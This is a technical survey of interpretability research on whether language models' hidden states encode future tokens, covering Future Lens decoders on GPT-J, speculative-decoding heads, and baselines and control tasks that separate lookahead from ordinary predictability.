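# Decoding Future Tokens from the Hidden States of Language Models

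## What hidden states are and what looking ahead could mean

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. For each piece it reads or writes, it computes long lists of numbers. Researchers can often use the numbers at one place in a text to guess words the model will write several places later, even though models are usually trained to predict only the next piece. This work is part of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Researchers study how to make these guesses, how much of their accuracy comes from text being predictable anyway, and whether models prepare for later words and then use what they have prepared.

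### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A token is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained decoders to read later tokens from a single internal vector of the model GPT-J-6B, which has a vocabulary of 50,400 tokens. The model turns each input token into a vector of 4,096 numbers and passes the vectors through 28 layers, each of which revises all of them. The vector at one token position after one layer is a *hidden state*, so a prompt of six tokens produces 168 hidden states in GPT-J.

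Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer layer revises a hidden state by adding something to it:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the state that enters layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is the layer's contribution, which has two parts. The first, *attention*, brings in information from other positions. Each position produces two vectors, a key and a value. A later position compares its own query vector with the keys and takes in mostly the values whose keys match best. The second part, a feed-forward network, or MLP, then processes each position separately. In a language model, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

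At the first layer, the vector at a position encodes little more than which token is there, according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). By the last layer, the vector contains the information the model uses to predict the next token. The model multiplies this final vector by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then uses the softmax formula to turn the scores into probabilities. To generate text, the model picks a token, often the most probable one, adds it to the input and runs again.

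Next-token training adjusts the model's weights so that the true next token gets a high probability at every position of a large body of text. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_T$ the loss, the quantity that training tries to lower, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{\log p(x_2 \mid x_1) + \log p(x_3 \mid x_1, x_2) + \cdots + \log p(x_T \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{T-1})}{T-1}$$

Before transformers, most language models were recurrent networks, and some studies of lookahead use them. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, describes a recurrent network as computing its state at each position from the previous position's state and the current input. The network retains information about earlier text only through this state. If a verb must agree with a plural subject ten words earlier, the states in between have to record that the subject is plural. A transformer's states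 don't have to do this, because the model keeps the keys and values of every earlier position and can attend to the subject directly. Information about later text is therefore less surprising in a recurrent network's state than in a transformer's.

### What the state at "in" could hold about "York"

To take an example from Pal and colleagues, suppose a model reads "Madison Square Garden is located in" and then writes "New York City". If each word is one token, the final state at "in" has to yield "New", because the model predicts the next token from that state. Do the states at "in" also hold any information about "York"?

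This report measures distance from the position of the hidden state, with the next token at k=1. For the hidden state at "in", "New" is at k=1, "York" at k=2 and "City" at k=3. Some papers number tokens differently. Pal and colleagues number the next token 0, so their N=1 is k=2 here.

The model computes the vector at "in" only from the six words up to and including "in", so the vector would be the same if the text went on with "Manhattan" or "a busy part of town". Any information in the vector about "York" is an inference from those six words, just as a person who hears them might think of the city.

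In one sense, though, the final state must contain information about later tokens. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely give a transformer different final states at the last token. The probability that two prompts share a state is zero for randomly drawn starting weights, and it stays zero under ordinary training. The paper also reports no collisions in billions of comparisons across six models. The final state at "in" therefore identifies its prompt, so a decoder of unlimited power could recover the prompt, run the language model on it and print "York", "City" and the rest of the paragraph. The paper's own recovery algorithm uses the states at every position, not just the last. Since the theorem already implies that the state contains information about "York", it is more useful to ask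 how simple a decoder can be and still extract it. Any accuracy figure is relative to the decoder that achieved it.

The text after "New" can still depend on the state at "in". Once the model has written "New", it runs its layers at that position, where attention can read values computed at "in". The model may then compute "York" at "New" by attending to "Madison Square Garden", or it may use something the layers had already computed at "in".

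Training rewards both routes. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, split the gradient, the signal by which training adjusts the weights, according to the position whose computation it changes. Write $\ell_j$ for the loss at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ for the weights as the model applies them at position $i$. Then

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\Big[\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i + \sum_{j=i+1}^{T-1}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j\Big]$$

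If $i$ is the position of "in", the first term in the bracket adjusts the computation there to make "New" more probable. The inner sum adjusts the same computation to improve the predictions at "New", where the target is "York", and at every later position. This explains most of what seems odd about lookahead. The loss at each position concerns one token, but training also adjusts the computation there to reduce all the later losses.

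A hidden state's two jobs, predicting the next token and carrying information for later positions, seem to interfere with each other. Monea and colleagues built a transformer with an extra slot after each token, took the predictions from the extra slots, and let distant later positions read only from the original ones. It reached a lower loss than a standard transformer at all five sizes they trained, from 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters. It also beat a control that had the same extra computation but didn't separate the two jobs. This is fair evidence that ordinary hidden states carry information for later positions, and that doing so makes the next prediction somewhat worse. However, that information could be a record of the text so far rather than anything about particular later tokens.

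### Ways to read a state and ways to change it

The simplest way to read an intermediate state is to treat it as if it were the last one. The *logit lens* applies the output layer to it directly, which amounts to deleting the contributions of all the layers still to come. Applied layer by layer to GPT-2, it gives predictions that converge gradually on the model's final answer. It is unreliable elsewhere. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in the models BLOOM and OPT 125M its top guess was often the input token itself in more than half of the layers. One cause is that a model may represent the same thing differently at different layers. Their *tuned lens* corrects for this with a learned matrix $A_\ell$ and a learned vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

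$$\text{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

They fitted these to reproduce the model's own final probabilities, not the true next token, so that the training would not reward the lens for learning things about text that the model had not learned.

Both lenses give a prediction for k=1. The *Jacobian lens* of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also covers later positions. It measures how a small change to a state at one position would shift the final-layer states at that position and all later ones, averages this over a thousand prompts, and uses the average in place of the remaining layers. The result is a list of tokens that the state tends to make the model write, now or later. Because the method averages over distances, the list does not show whether a token such as "York" would come at k=2 or k=20.

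A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to predict some quantity from hidden states while the language model stays frozen. The quantity can be the token at k=2, the length of the coming answer or almost anything else. But Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) note in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* that a probe's score overstates what a state holds if the probe learns to do the task on its own, and that the score may mean little without a reasonable baseline.

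Unlike lenses and probes, *activation patching* changes the model's run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the technique as overwriting some of a model's internal values during one run with values saved from a run on a different input, and observing the effect on the output. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome". The experimenter runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces the state at one layer and one position with the state from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that state was enough to produce the Paris answer in the new setting. If nothing changes, the relevant information was elsewhere.

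A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to a hidden state to push the output towards some property. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, give the operation in this form:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

The vector $\Delta$ sets the direction, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the push relative to the length of the state. Patching replaces a state with one that the model computed for some other text, whereas steering can produce a state that the model would never compute for any text. A large effect from a large push may therefore not reflect how the model normally works.

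Both methods are more informative when researchers know what the parts of a state represent. Individual numbers in a hidden state seldom represent anything recognisable, so researchers look for *features*, which are directions in the space of hidden states that each represent an identifiable property. A *sparse autoencoder* is an auxiliary network that learns a large dictionary of these directions and reconstructs each state as a sum of a few of them. A *transcoder* predicts the output of one of the model's MLPs from its input, using a long list of features, nearly all of which are zero on any given text. Researchers label a feature by looking at the passages where it is most active and the tokens whose scores it raises. With transcoders, they can also trace how features affect one another from the prompt to the output, and map these connections as a circuit.

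### Four claims that are easy to confuse

The statement that a model looks ahead can mean at least four things, and each calls for its own kind of study.

| Claim | In the example | Studies that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| A decoder can recover a later token from the state | Some decoder gets "York" from the vector at "in" | Lenses, probes and other trained decoders |
| It does so better than ordinary statistics allow | The decoder beats a guess based on "New" or on the nearby words | Comparisons with baselines |
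| The model computed the information for later use | Training shaped the computation at "in" for the sake of "York" | Training runs that block the influence of later losses; tracing of the training signal |
| The model uses the information | A change to it at "in" changes what the model writes after "New" | Patching, steering and circuit tracing |

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, explain why successfully decoding future tokens isn't enough to show planning. A probe could probably predict many future tokens of a model that always outputs the same token, or one that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, though neither task requires planning. "York" is a milder example. A decoder that extracts only "New" from the hidden state, but has learned in training which words commonly follow others, will often predict "York" correctly.

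A decoder that beats such guesses doesn't show why the hidden state contains information about later tokens. Wu and colleagues describe two possible reasons. In *breadcrumbs*, features that the model computes for the next token happen to help with later tokens too. For example, to write "New" and not "London", the model presumably has to choose the city, and a representation of New York City helps predict both "New" and "York". In *pre-caching*, the model computes features at one position because they help at later ones, even if they don't help predict the next token.

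A hidden state can also contain information that the model doesn't use. The vector at "in" might encode "York" in a form that any probe could read, but the model might still work out the name afresh from "Madison Square Garden" when it reaches "New". *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports something similar for all sizes of Qwen3 up to 32 billion parameters and of Llama-3 up to 70 billion. At a line break, these models had information compatible with a plan, but what they wrote next depended on the last word before the break.

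Showing that a model uses a feature to predict a later token also doesn't establish that the feature was learned for that purpose. If patching the state at "in" changes "York" to something else, the result is consistent with both breadcrumbs and pre-caching. Intervening on a finished model can show how the model uses a feature, but it can't show which of the training losses put the feature there.

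*Planning* is a stronger claim than any of the four, at least as Hanna and Ameisen define it. The model must have a representation of a later token (k=2 or more) that causes it to write both that token and a context that fits it. Their counterexample is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent "Austin" at "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would probably write "is" next anyway, so the representation doesn't shape the words before "Austin". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) sets a similar test for single features. The later token must rank among the top few when researchers pass the feature's direction through the output layer, and subtracting that direction from the state must affect the token when the model writes the passage again.

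"New York City" is an awkward example by this standard. If a representation of "York" at "in" causes the model to write "New", the reason may only be that the model handles the name as one unit that takes three tokens. Hanna and Ameisen consider the same objection to one of their own tests, in which a coming word such as "accountant" decides between "a" and "an". They respond with a second test, in which a coming number decides between "is" and "are" and the single-unit explanation is much less plausible. The distance is longer in rhyming verse, where the model has to choose most of a line's words between the state and the rhyme.

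## Decoders trained to read later tokens from one hidden state

The logit lens and the tuned lens decode only the next token. Pal and colleagues also trained decoders for later tokens, and tested them on GPT-J-6B at distances up to k=4. Engineers have built similar decoders to speed up text generation by letting a model propose several tokens at once. Across this work, one hidden state is often enough to guess the token at k=2. However, some of these decoders also receive the tokens in between, so their accuracy doesn't show how well a later token can be predicted from the hidden state alone.

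### Four decoders for GPT-J

Write $h_T^\ell$ for the state at the last position $T$ of a text after layer $\ell$, and $x_{T+k}$ for the token that GPT-J writes $k$ tokens later. The simplest of the four decoders is a linear map $g$ from the state to a score for each token in the vocabulary:

$$\hat p(x_{T+k}) = \text{softmax}\big(g(h_T^\ell)\big)$$

Another decoder estimates a later state and leaves the last step to GPT-J. The model predicts $x_{T+k}$ from the final-layer state at position $T+k-1$. Pal and colleagues therefore trained a linear map $f$ to estimate that state, and applied the model's own output layer $D$ to the estimate:

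$$\hat h^{28}_{T+k-1} = f(h_T^\ell), \qquad \hat p(x_{T+k}) = D\big(\hat h^{28}_{T+k-1}\big)$$

In the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in", with $k=2$, $f$ takes the state at "in" and estimates the final state at "New", which should decode to "York". $f$ is a tuned lens that predicts the state at a later position. For both kinds of linear decoder, the researchers trained a separate map for every layer and every distance.

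They also used GPT-J itself as a decoder, by means of activation patching. They ran the model on an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and overwrote the state at the prompt's last position with the state from "in". If the model then writes "New York City", which nothing in the prompt suggests, the transplanted state must have supplied the information. Write $G$ for the whole model, $c_1, \ldots, c_M$ for the prompt, and a double bar for the replacement. The prediction is then

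$$\hat p(x_{T+k}) = G\big(c_1,\ldots,c_M,\;x_{T+1},\ldots,x_{T+k-1}\;\big\|\;h_M^\ell := h_T^\ell\big)$$

Pal and colleagues tried four fixed prompts of this sort. If a fixed prompt fails, the information may still be in the state, because a different prompt might bring it out. Their last method therefore trains the prompt. It consists of ten vectors that need not correspond to any real words, with a separate set for each layer. Training adjusts these vectors, and nothing in GPT-J, to make the predictions after the transplant match those in the original run:

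$$\min_{c_1,\ldots,c_{10}} \; \text{KL}\big(\hat p(x_{T+k})\,;\;p(x_{T+k})\big)$$

KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical. A prompt trained for k=2 worked best. It also did surprisingly well at k=3 and k=4, whereas prompts trained for other distances did poorly at k=2. This suggests that the learned prompt mostly helps GPT-J use whatever information the hidden state contains, and is not specialised for one distance.

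The researchers trained the linear maps on 100,000 token positions sampled from the Pile, the 825-gigabyte text collection used to train GPT-J, and the learned prompts on only 10,000 of these. They tested on another 1,000 positions, which had an average of 535 tokens of earlier text. They counted a prediction as correct if it matched GPT-J's own top choice for the same later token. They kept only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. This leaves out many of the least predictable passages, so accuracy would presumably be lower on unselected text.

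### Accuracy up to four tokens ahead

The table gives each method's accuracy at its best layer, in per cent.

| Decoder | k=1 | k=2 | k=3 | k=4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map to the vocabulary | 85.7 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 14.7 |
| Linear map to a final-layer state | 98.0 | 29.2 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| Transplant into a fixed prompt | 97.0 | 20.8 | 30.0 | 36.5 |
| Transplant into a learned prompt | 97.0 | 48.4 | 43.7 | 46.9 |

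With 1,000 test positions, a figure near 48% has a margin of error of about three points. As a baseline, Pal and colleagues used token counts from 900,000 documents in the Pile to build a bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it. It was right 20.1% of the time at k=2. The linear maps beat it by seven to nine points and the learned prompt beat it by 28, while the fixed prompts barely matched it.

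The accuracy of the linear maps falls with distance, as expected, but the accuracy of the fixed prompts rises from 20.8% to 36.5%. A state is unlikely to contain more information about the fourth token than about the second. The fixed prompts improve because the formula for the transplant includes the true tokens $x_{T+1}, \ldots, x_{T+k-1}$, which the linear maps do not receive. To predict "York", the patched run receives "New" after the transplanted state. To predict "City", it receives "New York", and the state adds little to that.

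The linear scores therefore measure how often a linear map can predict the token at distance $k$ from the state alone, while the transplant scores measure how often GPT-J can predict it from the state and all the text in between. Because the 48.4% figure also depends on the intermediate tokens, it does not estimate how often the state at "in" yields "York" by itself, and a fair baseline for it would have to use those tokens too.

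The linear scores probably underestimate what a linear map could do. The map to the vocabulary has about 206 million weights, and the researchers fitted it to only 100,000 examples. The trained map reached 85.7% at k=1, whereas GPT-J's own output layer, which is linear apart from a normalisation step, gets every k=1 prediction right by definition. With more data, the scores at k=2 and beyond would probably have been higher too.

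Pal and colleagues also report surprisal, which is minus the log of the probability that GPT-J gives to a decoder's top guess, so lower is better. From k=2 to k=4, the average was between 3.9 and 4.5 for the learned prompt and between 13 and 15.3 for the linear maps. This suggests that the learned prompt's wrong tokens are often plausible continuations, while the linear maps' wrong tokens tend to be ones that GPT-J would almost never write. The intermediate tokens must account for some of this difference, since a model with "New" in its context is unlikely to predict a token that can't follow it.

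### Which layers and which text

The learned prompt's accuracy peaks at the last layer for k=1 and at the middle layers, around layer 14, for k=2 and beyond. Pal and colleagues take the middle-layer peak as a sign that these layers encode information about later tokens. The last layers could plausibly concentrate on the next token, but the transplant can't show this, because accuracy at k=2 and beyond has to fall towards the top of the network whatever the states there contain. The position of "New" can take information from the transplanted state only through attention in the layers above the transplant, and a transplant at layer 28 leaves no such layers. The state then fixes the next token but has no further effect on later ones, so accuracy at k=2 measures only how well GPT-J guesses "York" from "New" and the prompt.

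The linear maps don't have this limitation, and they don't seem to work best in the middle layers. At layer 14, the map to a final-layer state was right about 25% of the time at k=2, so its best score of 29.2% came from another layer. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) fits the same kind of map to states where a model chooses between "a" and "an", and finds that the word after the article can be decoded in late layers.

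Accuracy also depends heavily on how predictable the text is. At k=2, the learned prompt was right 26% of the time when the model's confidence in its next-token prediction was below 30%, 57% when it was between 30% and 60%, 77% when it was between 60% and 90%, and 95% when it was above 90%. Pal and colleagues suggest that users can trust the decoded tokens when the model is confident. That is sensible advice for a tool, but high accuracy in those cases is weak evidence of lookahead, because a model is often most confident in the middle of a stock phrase or a repeated passage, where the token at k=2 is easy to guess from the token at k=1.

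Long names do not account for most of the successes in GPT-J, even though a model could store a name like "New York City" as a unit. On names of several tokens, the learned prompt scored 44% at k=2, 42% at k=3 and 37% at k=4. These scores are slightly below the overall ones at k=2 and k=3, and ten points below at k=4.

The kind of token at position $T$ mattered more. When it was a lowercase token that begins a new word, such as " sense", the learned prompt at layer 14 was right 51.9% of the time at k=2, compared with 20.8% for the linear map to a final-layer state. When it was a lowercase fragment from inside a word, such as "ension", the gap was much smaller, at 32.5% against 25.2%. In Pal and colleagues' table, the learned prompt did worse than the linear maps on uppercase fragments, at 23.3% against 26.3% and 29.2%, although they state that it did better for every kind of token. Only about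 24 test positions fell into this group.

### The "Marty McFly from" display

The researchers turned the learned prompt into a visual tool, the Future Lens, which shows a grid with a column for each token of a text and a row for each layer. Each cell contains the four tokens decoded from one hidden state, for k=1 to k=4, with a darker background where the decoder is more confident. Their example is the text "Marty McFly from", which GPT-J splits into "Mart", "y", "Mc", "Fly" and "from". Marty McFly is the hero of the film *Back to the Future*. The column for "from" includes these cells, as Pal and colleagues print them:

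| Layer | Tokens decoded from the state at "from" |
|---|---|
| 5 | Oklahoma first time I |
| 9 | Australia movie "The |
| 13 | Boston movie "Back |
| 17 | movie Back to the |
| 24 | 1989 to the Future |
| 25 | Back to the Future |
| 26 | Back movie "Back |
| 28 | Back future. |

In the lower half of the network, the token decoded for k=1 is usually a place, such as Havana, Oklahoma, Australia or Germany, as one would guess from the word "from" alone. The word "movie" first appears at layer 7, in the slot for k=2, and "Back" at layer 13, in the slot for k=4. At layer 24 the later tokens are all correct but the next one is still wrong, and the whole title appears at layer 25. "Back" is still there at layers 26 and 28, but the rest of the title no longer follows it, as expected from the limitation on late transplants.

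Other columns show that a decoded sequence can be only loosely related to the text that follows. At "y", when the model has read only "Marty", layers 10 to 19 give the surname "Donough", as in McDonough, which is a reasonable guess but turns out to be wrong. At "Fly", layers 10 to 24 give "Marty McFly" for k=2 to k=4. This could be a forecast, since names recur in text, or it could come from the state's record of the name the model has just read. The display does not show which.

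### Prediction heads on frozen models

A language model normally has to run once for every token it writes. In *speculative decoding*, a fast drafter proposes several tokens, the model checks them all in a single run, and the system keeps those that come before the first one the model would not have produced. The text is the same as it would be without the drafter, but it is generated faster. The drafter can be a set of small decoders, or *heads*, that read the model's own hidden states.

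Cai, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Medusa*, added up to five such heads to Vicuna, a family of chat models. All of them read the final-layer state at the current position. With $k$ as the distance of the token to predict, starting at 2, each head computes

$$\hat p(x_{t+k}) = \text{softmax}\Big(W_2^{(k)}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_1^{(k)} h_t) + h_t\big)\Big)$$

where SiLU is a simple nonlinear function. $W_2$ starts as a copy of the model's output layer and $W_1$ starts at zero, so an untrained head simply repeats the prediction for the next token. In the version that leaves Vicuna itself frozen, training the heads for the 7-billion-parameter model took about five hours on one graphics processor. The loss grew with distance, and the researchers gave the farther heads less weight. The frozen 7-billion and 13-billion models then generated text 2.18 and 2.33 times as fast. Training the heads and the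 model together gave larger gains, but then the states are no longer those of an ordinary next-token model.

These speeds depend on hardware and on how many candidate continuations the model checks at once, so they are weak evidence of what the states contain. The heads' accuracy is more useful. In the post announcing the method, Cai, Li and colleagues (2023) reported that on the Vicuna models, the heads' top guess at k=2 was right about 60% of the time, and the right token was among their top five guesses over 80% of the time.

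This is twice the accuracy of the linear maps for GPT-J at the same distance, even though both methods receive only one state and no intermediate tokens. The heads may be more accurate because they are nonlinear, had much more training data, and start from a working output layer. Vicuna's chat replies are also likely to be more predictable than passages from the Pile. Without a baseline on the same text, there is no way to tell how much each difference contributes.

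Like the linear maps, the Medusa heads predict each token separately, so the head for k=3 has no information about which token the head for k=2 proposed. In *Hydra*, Ankner, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2024) gave each head the earlier proposals as an additional input and left Vicuna frozen. The model then accepted up to 0.46 more tokens per run. They attribute this to the strong dependence between neighbouring tokens. The same dependence helps the transplant methods in Future Lens, which receive the true intermediate tokens rather than a head's guesses.

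Mehra, Alonso Garcia and Mauch (2025), in *On multi-token prediction for efficient LLM inference*, asked how much a head misses. They used four Pythia models, trained only to predict the next token, on translation from German to English. Their head for k=2 was a retrained copy of the model's last layer. It can attend to the states at all earlier positions, so it has more to work with than a decoder of one state. They compared it with the prediction that the model's own probabilities imply when the next token is unknown:

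$$p(x_{t+2} \mid x_{\le t}) = \sum_{y} p(x_{t+2} \mid x_{\le t},\, y)\; p(y \mid x_{\le t})$$

Computing this sum requires running the model again for each plausible next token $y$ and weighting each result by the probability of $y$. For "Madison Square Garden is located in", the sum would combine the model's predictions after "New", "Manhattan", "the" and so on. This is too slow to be useful for generation, but it shows how well the model can predict the second token without being given the first. The table gives the share of test tokens at k=2 that were among the top five predictions.

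| Parameters | Head on the frozen model | Sum over next tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 50.0% | 68.2% |
| 1 billion | 59.0% | 73.0% |
| 1.4 billion | 57.3% | 76.0% |
| 2.8 billion | 60.7% | 77.7% |

The head falls short by 14 to 19 points. The models behind the right-hand column had some extra training on translation, which gives them a slight advantage. But they had the same advantage at k=1, where the gap was only two to three points. So much of what a model can work out about the second token seems unavailable to a head of this size until the model has read the first.

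Mehra and colleagues attribute this to specialisation. Using the logit lens, they found that the larger models come close to their final next-token prediction well before the last layer, and they infer that the network has probably discarded information that would help at k=2. "Discarded" may be too strong, because Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely lead to different final states. A safer claim is that the information is no longer in a form that a one-layer head can recover.

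Engineers still use such heads. *Accelerating OpenPangu Inference on NPU via Speculative Decoding* (2026) describes Medusa heads on a frozen seven-billion-parameter model. *Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing* (2026) gets several tokens from a model without training anything, and cites Future Lens as the reason to expect this to work. *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) uses speculative decoding to measure how much usable information a model has about later tokens. This measure usefully counts whole runs of correct tokens, but it measures the model and its drafter together, so a better drafter raises it even if the hidden states stay the same.

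### The linear maps on a newer model

*Looped Models are Fast Multi-Token Predictors* (Suleymanzade, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) repeated the linear part of Future Lens on Llama 3.2 1B, a 16-layer model. A separate linear map was trained for each layer and each distance from k=1 to k=3, and its output was passed through the model's own output layer. Each map started as the identity, which makes it a logit lens before training. The text was worked solutions to mathematics problems, short programs and reasoning questions, and the maps had to predict its actual tokens, not the tokens the model itself would generate.

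The maps were meant to compare Llama with LayerSkip, a version of the same model with further training that also penalises wrong next-token predictions at early layers. At k=1, which the extra training targets directly, the maps for LayerSkip were more accurate at every intermediate layer, by up to 22 points. They were also more accurate at k=2 and k=3, which the extra training doesn't target directly, although the advantage shrank with distance. The exception was k=3 on a set of programming problems, where the two models stayed within a point of each other at every layer.

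A stronger decoder gave a similar result. Suleymanzade and colleagues trained small adapters that let the first few layers of each model draft a block of tokens at once. On two sets of mathematics problems, drafting with the first four layers made generation 2.5 to 3 times as fast for Llama and 3.5 to 4 times as fast for LayerSkip. These drafters can also attend to earlier positions, so the result doesn't test single states.

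Because the two models share an architecture and the maps used the same text for both, the comparison shows that training early layers to predict the next token also makes later tokens easier to decode from them. The breadcrumbs account predicts this, since features that help with "New" should also help with "York". Suleymanzade and colleagues argue that their maps extract only information already in the state, because the output layer stays frozen. However, the linear map before the output layer is trained, so it can learn which tokens tend to follow which. Accuracy at k=2 could therefore rise just because LayerSkip's early states encode the next token more clearly.

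## Baselines that separate lookahead from ordinary predictability

Once a decoder has predicted "New" from the hidden state, it can often predict "York" without further help from the state. Its accuracy at k=2 and beyond therefore reflects both the information the state holds about later tokens and what the decoder has learned about how text usually continues. Researchers use baselines and controls to separate the two, but most of these address only one kind of ordinary predictability.

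### How far the next token gets a decoder

The sum over next tokens that Mehra and colleagues used as a yardstick also shows that a token at k=2 can be predictable without any lookahead. Each term is the probability of one next token times the probability that the later token follows it. Suppose the model gives "New" a probability of 0.6 after "Madison Square Garden is located in", and then gives "York" a probability of 0.9 after "New". If no other next token leads to "York", the sum is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. "York" then has a 54% chance of being the token two positions ahead, even if the model computes nothing about "York" until it has processed "New".

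A decoder of one state can't look up the 0.9, which takes another run of the model. But its training data show how often each token follows each other token in general. With those frequencies in place of the 0.9, its estimate for a token $z$ at k=2 is a sum over the possible next tokens $y$:

$$q(z) = \sum_y p(y \mid x_{\le t})\; p(z \mid y)$$

If "York" follows 40% of occurrences of "New", then $q$ for "York" is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which may well make it the top guess. The next-token prediction is the only information a decoder needs from the state to match $q$. Only accuracy above that of $q$ can come from anything else in the state.

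Even a linear decoder can do this. The output layer's weights for "New" give a high score when "New" is coming next, so a decoder for k=2 can predict "York" by using similar weights.

Scores may also be higher than these probabilities suggest when the target is the model's own top choice, as it was for Pal and colleagues. In the example, the model's top choice is "New" after the prompt and "York" after "New", so a decoder that always predicts "York" after "New" is right every time on this prompt, not 54% of the time.

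The chain is much longer in fixed phrases. After "at the end of", the words "the day" are almost certain. If each token in a stock phrase has a 95% chance given the ones before it, a decoder can still guess the token at k=4 with about 81% accuracy. Frequent tokens don't need a chain, since a decoder that always guesses a comma will sometimes be right at any distance.

In an article about basketball, a topic word like "game" might be fifty times as common as in other text. A decoder that recovers only the topic can use this higher frequency almost as well at k=20 as at k=2, so predictions that stay accurate at large k aren't necessarily evidence of lookahead.

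### Token counts and the choice of test positions

A unigram baseline always guesses the most frequent tokens, so a decoder that beats it must be using more than token frequency. A bigram baseline also accounts for common pairs such as "New York". Neither accounts for longer phrases or topic, so lookahead explains only part of the nine points by which Pal and colleagues' best linear map beat their bigram model at k=2. They acknowledge that they had few baselines and suggest recurrent networks as another.

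The choice of test positions matters as much as the baseline. Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J predicted the next token correctly. In the example, if the model's probabilities are accurate, the text continues with "New" 60% of the time. Keeping only those cases raises the chance of "York" at k=2 from 54% to 90%, although the hidden state at "in" is the same.

The filter also changes which positions remain. Suppose the model is 90% confident at half of all positions and 30% confident at the other half. The filter keeps 90% of the confident half and 30% of the rest, so confident positions make up three quarters of the test set. Later tokens are easiest to guess at these positions, so filtering raises the measured accuracy. It also raises the accuracy of a baseline measured on the same positions, so the comparison can still be fair, but neither accuracy applies to ordinary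 text.

*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* addresses this directly by comparing states just before "a" or "an" with states at randomly chosen positions. It keeps an article position only if the model's top guess is right for both the article and the word after it, which is an even stricter filter than in Future Lens, and the random positions have to pass the same test. In late layers of three small models, the decoder's top five guesses included the word after the article about 90% of the time at best, far more often than they included the corresponding word at the random positions. So neither the filter nor the decoder's training explains the result by itself. However, the article positions that pass the filter may involve stock phrases such as "a lot of" more often than the random positions that pass, and the control doesn't match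 positions for that.

### Random labels and untrained models

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect probes that learn a task on their own and use the hidden state only to identify the input. Their probes assigned each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as noun or verb, using the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model built from recurrent networks. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred. A probe can only learn these tags by memorising them word by word. They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control.

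| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but the large nonlinear one can memorise nearly any labelling of words. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps the probe memorise their labels.

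A control task for lookahead could assign each token a fixed, random successor. If "New" were assigned "pepper", the label for k=2 would be "pepper" whenever the next token is "New". A probe that learned these labels about as well as the real ones would have enough capacity to memorize a table of successors, and its score on the real k=2 labels might reflect little else. Even a linear probe could do well on this control, for the reason given above.

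*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for always giving a word the same label, when a word like "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. Pure memorisation is therefore the best solution to a control task, which makes the control a poor imitation of a language task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random labels drops substantially when the states come from a model with random weights, so control accuracy depends on the states as well as on the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the states, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A memorised table takes more bits to describe than a simple rule.

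Random labels can also be tied to position in the text instead of to words. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict from a hidden state whether a model will succeed on a question. Success rates differ between positions, so a probe could score well just by identifying the position. One of the study's controls shuffles the true labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks the link to individual questions. The real probes scored higher than the control in all 50 cases, with an average AUROC gap of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B (an AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking). A similar shuffle would suit tests of lookahead in poems or code, where the position in a line already makes some later tokens likely.

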